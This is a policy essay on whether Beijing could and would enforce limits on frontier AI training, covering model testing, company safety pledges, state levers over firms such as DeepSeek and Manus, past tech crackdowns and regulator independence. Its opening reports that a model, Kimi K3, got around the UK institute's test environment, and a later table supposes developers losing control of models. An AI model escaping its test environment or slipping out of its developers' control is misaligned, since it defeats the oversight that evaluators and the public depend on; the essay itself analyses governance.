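China has some ability to test AI models for danger. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, reported on 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. It rated two as high-risk, partly because of how often people without expertise could get complete attack code from them. Open release helps because anyone can download the weights and test the model as hard as they like. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested Kimi K3, and according to The Standard, researchers said in the summer of 2026 that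 the model had got around the institute's test environment.

Catastrophic-risk tests at filing would probably work moderately well for models that Chinese companies publish or launch, if the state paid for expert testers and didn't rely on the companies' own results. They would do little about a model that a company keeps to itself, because officials can't sample its answers and under Article 2 the company doesn't have to file. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that their proposal would solve this. They accept that it depends on good evaluations and honest companies, and that self-auditing can lead to under-reporting. To reach internal models, China would have to test them before or during training, which would require a new rule and inspectors with access to the company's computers.

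### Promises that Beijing could enforce

Enforcement also requires commitments that companies can be held to. Chinese companies have made several voluntary commitments, and Zhang and colleagues list the main ones. In December 2024, seventeen firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance, promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards. A revised version in July 2025 added a pledge to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed.

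The strongest promise came at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, when 20 companies agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set in advance. Three of them were Chinese: MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI. None of the three has published the safety framework it promised, though five of the other 17 signatories haven't either. Outsiders can't tell whether a company has crossed a threshold it never announced. Only three of 13 Chinese developers in a survey by Concordia AI, a safety research group, had published results of risk evaluations. A source told the South China Morning Post that DeepSeek had tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills, but the company hasn't published the results.

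The Chinese government has made no promise to limit training. When American AI researchers and executives urged caution in September 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called for stronger safeguards against AI "getting out of control" and for global governance led by the United Nations (PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026)), but he announced no pause or ceiling.

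Talks with Washington have gone a little further. After a summit between Trump and Xi that month, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with another exchange due by November, according to Axios. By mid-October the two sides had made progress on both, according to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News. The incident channel could matter a great deal in an emergency, but it sets no rules on training models that a company could break.

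If the two governments ever agreed on a ceiling for training compute, Chinese officials could take the threshold from their draft export rules, which already use 10^26 FLOP to define a leading model. They would still need a rule applying that threshold to training inside China and a register of large training runs to check compliance.

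## Would Beijing act against an AI company it wants to succeed?

A ceiling on training compute would do little if officials wouldn't enforce it against DeepSeek. China's leaders can stop an AI company, and they used that power several times in 2025 and 2026. Nearly every time, they were trying to keep technology, data or people inside China, or to make companies buy Chinese chips. As far as is publicly known, they have never made a leading developer abandon a model because it was dangerous.

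### What officials can do to a company

Some of this power comes from licences. Developers need permission to launch a public chatbot, and the export rules that Beijing proposed in October 2026 would require a licence to send the core technology of leading models abroad. Beijing has used export rules to gain a veto before. In 2020, according to The Business Times, it added algorithms to its export control list after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless an American company bought its US business. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, then needed Beijing's consent to sell.

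The state also buys into companies. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and the right to appoint one of its three directors. That director can't outvote the other two but can learn the company's plans early. State money is now reaching DeepSeek too. The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race* reported in October 2026 that the company had raised about 100 billion yuan, twice its original target, and that many of the investors had state or big corporate backing. State-backed shareholders could put pressure on DeepSeek, but they would also lose money if officials crippled it.

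Companies must also let Communist Party members form a branch or committee. In private technology firms, the Party secretary is often a senior manager (a ByteDance vice-president held the post for years), so the committee may be too close to management to report on it. No Party committee is publicly known to have stopped an AI project.

Procurement gives officials more practical influence, because state-owned enterprises and local governments are big customers and officials can informally tell them what to buy. World Journal's *DeepSeek、月之暗面疑洩密被查 博通被盯上*, relaying the Financial Times, describes a review of switch chips from the American company Broadcom, which connect machines in data centres. State companies may rely on Broadcom for as much as 90 per cent of these chips, and the agency that oversees those companies might quietly tell them to buy fewer.

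Officials have given similar instructions about the chips that train AI. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. In 2026, according to ACS's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, President Trump said that Beijing had broadly refused to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's more powerful H200 because "they want to develop their own". Trump is not a neutral source, but his account is consistent with the CAC's reported instruction.

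The chip instructions are the best evidence that Beijing will slow down companies it favours. Nvidia's chips are better for training than the Chinese alternatives, so a developer who can't buy them has less compute in the short run. Beijing apparently accepted that slowdown to build up its own chip industry. It might accept a similar one for safety, but only if it cared about safety as much as it cares about independence from American suppliers.

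Finally, officials can stop people from leaving the country. In May 2026, The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported that some founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed approval to go abroad. Officials choose them by the importance of their work as well as by rank. In September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives needed approval too. Both reports rely on unnamed sources. If *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) is right, new entry-exit rules also gave the authorities a general power to keep engineers and founders in the country.

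He Jiankui lost his passport after breaking the rules, whereas these engineers need permission to leave the country because they are valuable. The same restriction would still work against an engineer who wanted to continue a forbidden project abroad.

### How Beijing undid the sale of Manus

Officials used several of these powers against Manus, a start-up that makes an AI agent. The company began in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore. Meta, the American owner of Facebook, announced on 29 December 2025 that it was buying Manus, reportedly for about $2 billion.

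Chinese regulators began reviewing Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus in January. In March they stopped two Manus co-founders from leaving the country, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state economic planner, prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to cancel it. By then the deal had closed and Meta had built Manus's technology into some of its products.

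According to IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*, Beijing claimed authority over Manus, a Singapore company, because regulators considered its product, developed by teams in Beijing and Wuhan, a Chinese asset. A person briefed on the order told the Financial Times that a completed deal is hard to unwind, and that the order was mostly a warning and a way to gain leverage before Trump met Xi.

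That prediction was wrong. By June Meta had cut all operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026) reports that Tencent, ZhenFund, HSG and other earlier shareholders bought the company back for $2 billion, and the founders took charge again on 1 September. Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound* reports that Manus was hiring people soon afterwards to build products for the Chinese market. By October it had $500 million in new funding, according to *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset* (Yu, 2026).

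The case is strong evidence of Beijing's power, since one of the world's richest companies gave up a finished purchase just over four months after the order. But it is weak evidence that Beijing would sacrifice AI progress, because China lost very little by the order. Manus went back to Chinese investors, the founders kept their jobs, and China regained a promising AI company. Duncan Clark, who chairs the consultancy BDA China, said the lesson for founders was that "if you start in China, you stay in China".

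### An inquiry into two national champions

DeepSeek and Moonshot are a better test, because Beijing wants them to succeed and they may have harmed the state. On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published a report accusing seven Chinese companies of misusing its Claude models. Anthropic said that DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers.

Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims* reports more than 23 million alleged exchanges for Moonshot between May and July and more than 12.1 million for DeepSeek over 14 days in July. Some requests came from engineers working on a case-management system for a Chinese police bureau. Others included footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them near military sites. Anthropic competes with both companies, and nobody has independently confirmed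 its claims.

The CAC reportedly summoned all seven companies. It then sent officials to question senior executives and staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks*. The original report, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, relies on unnamed sources and appeared by 22 September, so the regulator had acted within 12 days of Anthropic's publication.

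The regulator's choice of targets suggests that it cared much more about Chinese data reaching an American company than about Chinese companies exploiting Claude. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, notes that Alibaba's larger campaign was not the focus. Rahmoune (2026), in *IA : en Chine, DeepSeek et Moonshot visés par une enquête*, reports that other AI firms began auditing themselves, so they apparently understood the regulator's concern.

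Regulators had not decided whether to punish anyone and were weighing how serious the violations were and what the companies had intended, according to UDN's *DeepSeek、月之暗面被查 涉嫌將敏感數據輸美*. A month later DeepSeek had completed its export registration and was finishing its huge fundraising. No penalty is publicly known. Officials may have corrected the companies in private, as a Shanghai district did when it fined Xinhua Hospital, or may still be deciding. So far the inquiry has shown that the CAC can enter a favoured firm within days, but not that it will impose a serious penalty on one.

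### The crackdown on Ant, Alibaba and Didi

China has punished favoured firms severely before. The government had protected its internet companies from foreign competitors and held them up as successes, but from late 2020 it cracked down on several of them. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan's 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, lists antitrust investigations, record fines and state entities taking board seats. The dates and amounts below come from public announcements and reports from the time.

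| | Ant Group (payments and lending) | Alibaba (online shopping) | Didi (ride-hailing) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conduct at issue | Huge consumer lending business, built up from about 2015 | Making merchants sell only on its platform, from 2015 | Illegal collection of personal data, from June 2015 |
| What happened just before the state acted | Founder Jack Ma criticised financial regulators in a speech on 24 October 2020 | The same speech, since Ma also founded Alibaba | It listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021, reportedly after the CAC had suggested a delay |
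| First action | Suspension of its share sale on 3 November 2020 | Antitrust investigation in December 2020 | Security review two days after the listing, then removal from app stores |
| Fine | 7.1 billion yuan (about $1 billion), July 2023 | 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), April 2021 | 8.0 billion yuan ($1.2 billion), July 2022 |
| Easing | Officials signalled a return to normal supervision with the fine | Regulator declared the corrections complete in August 2024 | New users could sign up again from January 2023 |

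The crackdown was expensive. Ant had expected to raise at least $34 billion in what would have been the largest share sale in history. By common estimates, Chinese technology companies lost over $1 trillion in market value, though pandemic lockdowns and a property slump also pushed share prices down. Officials went even further with private tutoring, wrecking an industry that Singer and Sheehan note was worth tens of billions of dollars.

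The leaders later changed course. In February 2025 Xi met a group of entrepreneurs that included both Ma and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng.

Each case involved a real public risk. Ant had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan in consumer loans and kept only about 2 per cent of them on its own books, so banks would have suffered most of the losses if borrowers had stopped paying. Alibaba had taken away its merchants' freedom to sell elsewhere, and Didi held sensitive records of where its customers went.

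But all of this conduct had gone on for about five years or more. Regulators stopped Ant's share sale ten days after Ma's speech and opened the Didi review two days after the New York listing. The risks can explain the charges but not the timing. It is hard to know how much each motive mattered, because financial regulators had been trying to rein in Ant before Ma spoke, and the speech may have removed the last political obstacle to doing so.

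For AI, the timing of these crackdowns is the more worrying part. Beijing acted against Ant after Ma insulted regulators in public, and against Didi after it listed on a foreign stock exchange. A developer that quietly trained a forbidden model, avoided foreign investors and praised Party policy would do neither. But a developer that openly defied an order to stop could expect to be treated at least as harshly as Ant.

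### Two explanations of the swings

Singer and Sheehan argue that China's leaders tighten control over AI when they think Chinese technology is doing well and the economy is growing. When they think China is behind, they loosen control to favor growth.

| Period | Leaders' confidence in Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of around 6.5 per cent a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
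| 2020 to late 2022 | High, especially in facial recognition | Growth of 8.4 per cent in 2021 | Platform crackdown, first algorithm rules |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Shaken by ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1 per cent in 2022, high youth unemployment | Softer rules |
| Since early 2025 | High after DeepSeek's success | Weak | Unclear |

The clearest example of loosening is the 2023 regulation on generative AI. The CAC's April draft would have made developers guarantee the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data and outputs, which was practically impossible. Scholars published objections, and favoured companies, particularly Baidu, lobbied quietly. Under this pressure, the CAC dropped or softened much of the draft by July, before the rule took effect. Companies would probably lobby in the same way against a draft rule limiting training compute.

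Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, attributes the swings to how information and orders move through the Chinese state. In her book *High Wire* (2024), she describes a hierarchy of top leaders, regulators and firms. When leaders favour an industry, regulators have little to gain from confronting it, and bad news reaches the top late. Problems build until leaders become alarmed and signal that they want action. Agencies then compete to show loyalty and often go too far. Investors panic, the economy suffers, and leaders tell the regulators to ease off.

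Both accounts predict lenient treatment of a quiet, successful AI company while AI is a national priority, but they disagree on what would end it. For Singer and Sheehan, control can return without a disaster, because leaders feel confident and can bear the consequences. Beijing would then be strictest when Chinese companies are ahead and most permissive when they are behind and most tempted to cut corners. In Angela Huyue Zhang's account, something has to alarm the leaders first. In a 2024 article on China's AI rules, she warned that the lenient approach could let regulation fall so far behind that accidents or even disasters result.

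The events of 2026 partly fit both explanations. Beijing tightened control while Chinese AI was doing well and the economy remained weak, as Singer and Sheehan thought it might. But specific shocks, the Manus sale and the Anthropic report, preceded some of the toughest measures, which is closer to Angela Huyue Zhang's account. There has been only one full crackdown, so neither theory can reliably predict when the next one will happen.

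Singer and Sheehan also suggest that officials became more relaxed about chatbots because a chatbot answers each user separately, so a forbidden remark reaches one person, while a social media post can reach millions. The CAC approved 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. Officials' reasoning is sensible if the danger is political speech, but it would lead them to underestimate a model that helps one person make a pathogen, because a single private answer could do enormous harm.

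### Cities that fund AI companies and police them

Local governments have reason to shield the companies they are supposed to supervise. After the 2017 national AI plan, provinces and cities competed to become AI hubs by building research parks and paying subsidies. Liaoning, an industrial province in the north-east, is aiming for an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. An official with a target like that won't be eager to report that a local developer has broken the rules.

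Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, has a particularly close relationship with the company. Provincial authorities reportedly screen investors before they can meet DeepSeek's leaders and have told headhunters not to approach its staff. Some employees have reportedly handed in their passports. The province would also receive DeepSeek's applications for outside ethics review, and it handles the first stage of the company's chatbot filings. Its officials probably know more about DeepSeek than any inspector from Beijing, and have more to lose if the company fails.

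Air pollution enforcement shows how far local officials may go to evade Beijing. In 2016 environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into monitoring equipment to make the air look cleaner to the national government, and a court later jailed several of them. Beijing responded to local evasion across the country by sending its own inspection teams into the provinces, with authority to question and punish local leaders. The inspections improved enforcement, but they came only after years of visible smog.

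The biomedical cases had a milder version of this problem, since Shenzhen and Guangdong had supported He Jiankui and a Shanghai district was lenient with Xinhua.

Local protection matters less for the most famous developers, because the central government already watches them. The CAC went directly to DeepSeek's and Moonshot's offices. The greater danger is probably a second-rank developer in a province with few other successes, working in a data centre that the city helped pay for. It probably couldn't build a model as good as DeepSeek's from scratch, but it could take one of DeepSeek's published models and train it further in ways the central government had forbidden.

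### Is a handful of companies easier to control than thousands of hospitals?

China has tens of thousands of hospitals, but only a few dozen organisations could attempt a frontier training run, and perhaps ten of those matter most. Officials can visit all ten and speak to each founder within two weeks.

Punishing AI companies is harder. Patients can go to another hospital, and ending one gene therapy study did Shanghai little harm. Closing DeepSeek would remove one of China's strongest developers while the country is competing with the United States, and it would disrupt the state enterprises and local governments that have built its models into their work. Foreign pressure is another obstacle. When Washington banned DeepSeek from federal agencies' systems in October 2026, Beijing said it would protect Chinese firms, and a heavy penalty that week would have looked like agreement with the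 Americans.

However, officials can restrain a company without closing it. They can cancel one training run, remove one manager or delay one release. Beijing reversed the Manus sale and left the company in business. Alibaba's record fine was 4 per cent of its 2019 sales in China, which it could easily afford. A targeted order to stop a dangerous project would cost even less, so a company's importance protects it less than it first appears to.

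Private orders do little to deter anyone who doesn't hear about them. With ten big developers this hardly matters, because officials can warn each one directly. It matters more for the hundreds of smaller companies that fine-tune published models, because officials can't warn them all individually.

### Does it matter that regulators aren't independent?

Many proposals for a treaty on advanced AI rely on national regulators who can act without political interference. Critics doubt that China could provide such regulators. The CAC answers to the Party leadership, and a ministry that wants AI companies to grow also writes their ethics rules. Critics think officials under pressure from leaders, local governments and companies would make small concessions, perhaps accepting an understated compute figure or an easy test, until a forbidden model got through. The weakening of the 2023 regulation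 and Beijing's long tolerance of Ant, Alibaba and Didi support this view.

Others answer that independence doesn't matter, because a Chinese regulator with the leaders' support can do things that an independent Western one can't. It can halt the world's largest share sale two days before trading starts, without persuading a judge. The NDRC needed one short announcement to undo a finished acquisition, while an American regulator trying to do the same would probably spend years in court.

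Both sides are right, but about different situations. If the leaders want a threat stopped, a regulator that depends on them enforces the rules faster. If they don't know about a danger, or want the model anyway, that regulator can't overrule them. Independence is most valuable before the leaders have made up their minds, which is when a forbidden training run would need to be stopped.

China's civil nuclear industry suggests that a competent regulator can do a lot without being independent. The National Nuclear Safety Administration is part of a government ministry, China has invited foreign experts to review its work, and the country has had no major reactor accident. But nuclear inspectors know what makes a reactor safe, and Chinese leaders saw what happened at Chernobyl and Fukushima. AI inspectors have no agreed safety test, and AI has had no comparable disaster.

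### What would change the leaders' minds?

Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, found that safety had moved up Beijing's list of priorities but remained entangled with geopolitical competition and technological progress. Many Chinese officials and scholars also believe that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security, so they will see a halt to AI development as dangerous in itself.

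*Shooting the Suns*, an Ideas Letter essay on China and AI, describes everyday Party politics as looking for social forces that might become destabilising and deciding whether to accommodate, channel or suppress them, while keeping the economy growing. Several AI events could count as destabilising, but they would lead to different responses.

| Event | Likely response | Would it stop a dangerous training run? |
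| --- | --- | --- |
| Secret data reaches a foreign AI company | Inquiries, limits on foreign services | No |
| People use AI agents to organise protests | Removal of the agents, stricter filing | Probably not, since officials would target services |
| AI causes mass unemployment and unrest | Limits on replacing workers, aid for those who lose jobs | Probably not |
| An AI agent damages Chinese government or financial systems | Emergency shutdowns, inspections of developers | Quite possibly, if the damage is containable |
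| A foreign developer loses control of a model | Warnings, perhaps inspections | Possibly |
| A Chinese developer loses control of a model | Everything the state can do | Only if the model hasn't spread |

Of these, unemployment may be the most likely to alarm the leaders soon. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan writes that fear of job losses has shot up in China over the past two years, and that the Party has also begun to worry about the public's fear. But a government worried about jobs would slow the use of AI in offices and factories, and it might even welcome a secret model that stayed in the laboratory.

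An attack on Chinese systems would be more useful as a warning, because it would show officials that a capable model can do harm its owners didn't intend. The state could then move quickly. It halted Ant in ten days and He Jiankui's team in four, while a large training run takes about 100 days, so officials alarmed early in a run would have plenty of time to stop it. But they would have to be worried about the right company, and a run that hasn't yet produced a model gives them little reason to worry.

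Expert advice could also persuade leaders to act before any accident. The state consults scientists through internal channels, and several senior Chinese researchers take loss of control seriously. Xi told the Politburo in 2025 that AI could bring unprecedented risks. There may also be some openness to a slower pace. Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of Carnegie describe Chinese technology and policy circles, much like their American counterparts, as sceptical of calls for a slowdown rather than flatly opposed. But officials who are only open to persuasion are unlikely to halt a national champion on a forecast alone.

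A serious accident at a foreign company would give Beijing evidence without harming China. That evidence would help most if Chinese leaders concluded that their own companies could make the same mistake, but they might instead conclude that the Americans had been careless and that China now had a chance to overtake them.
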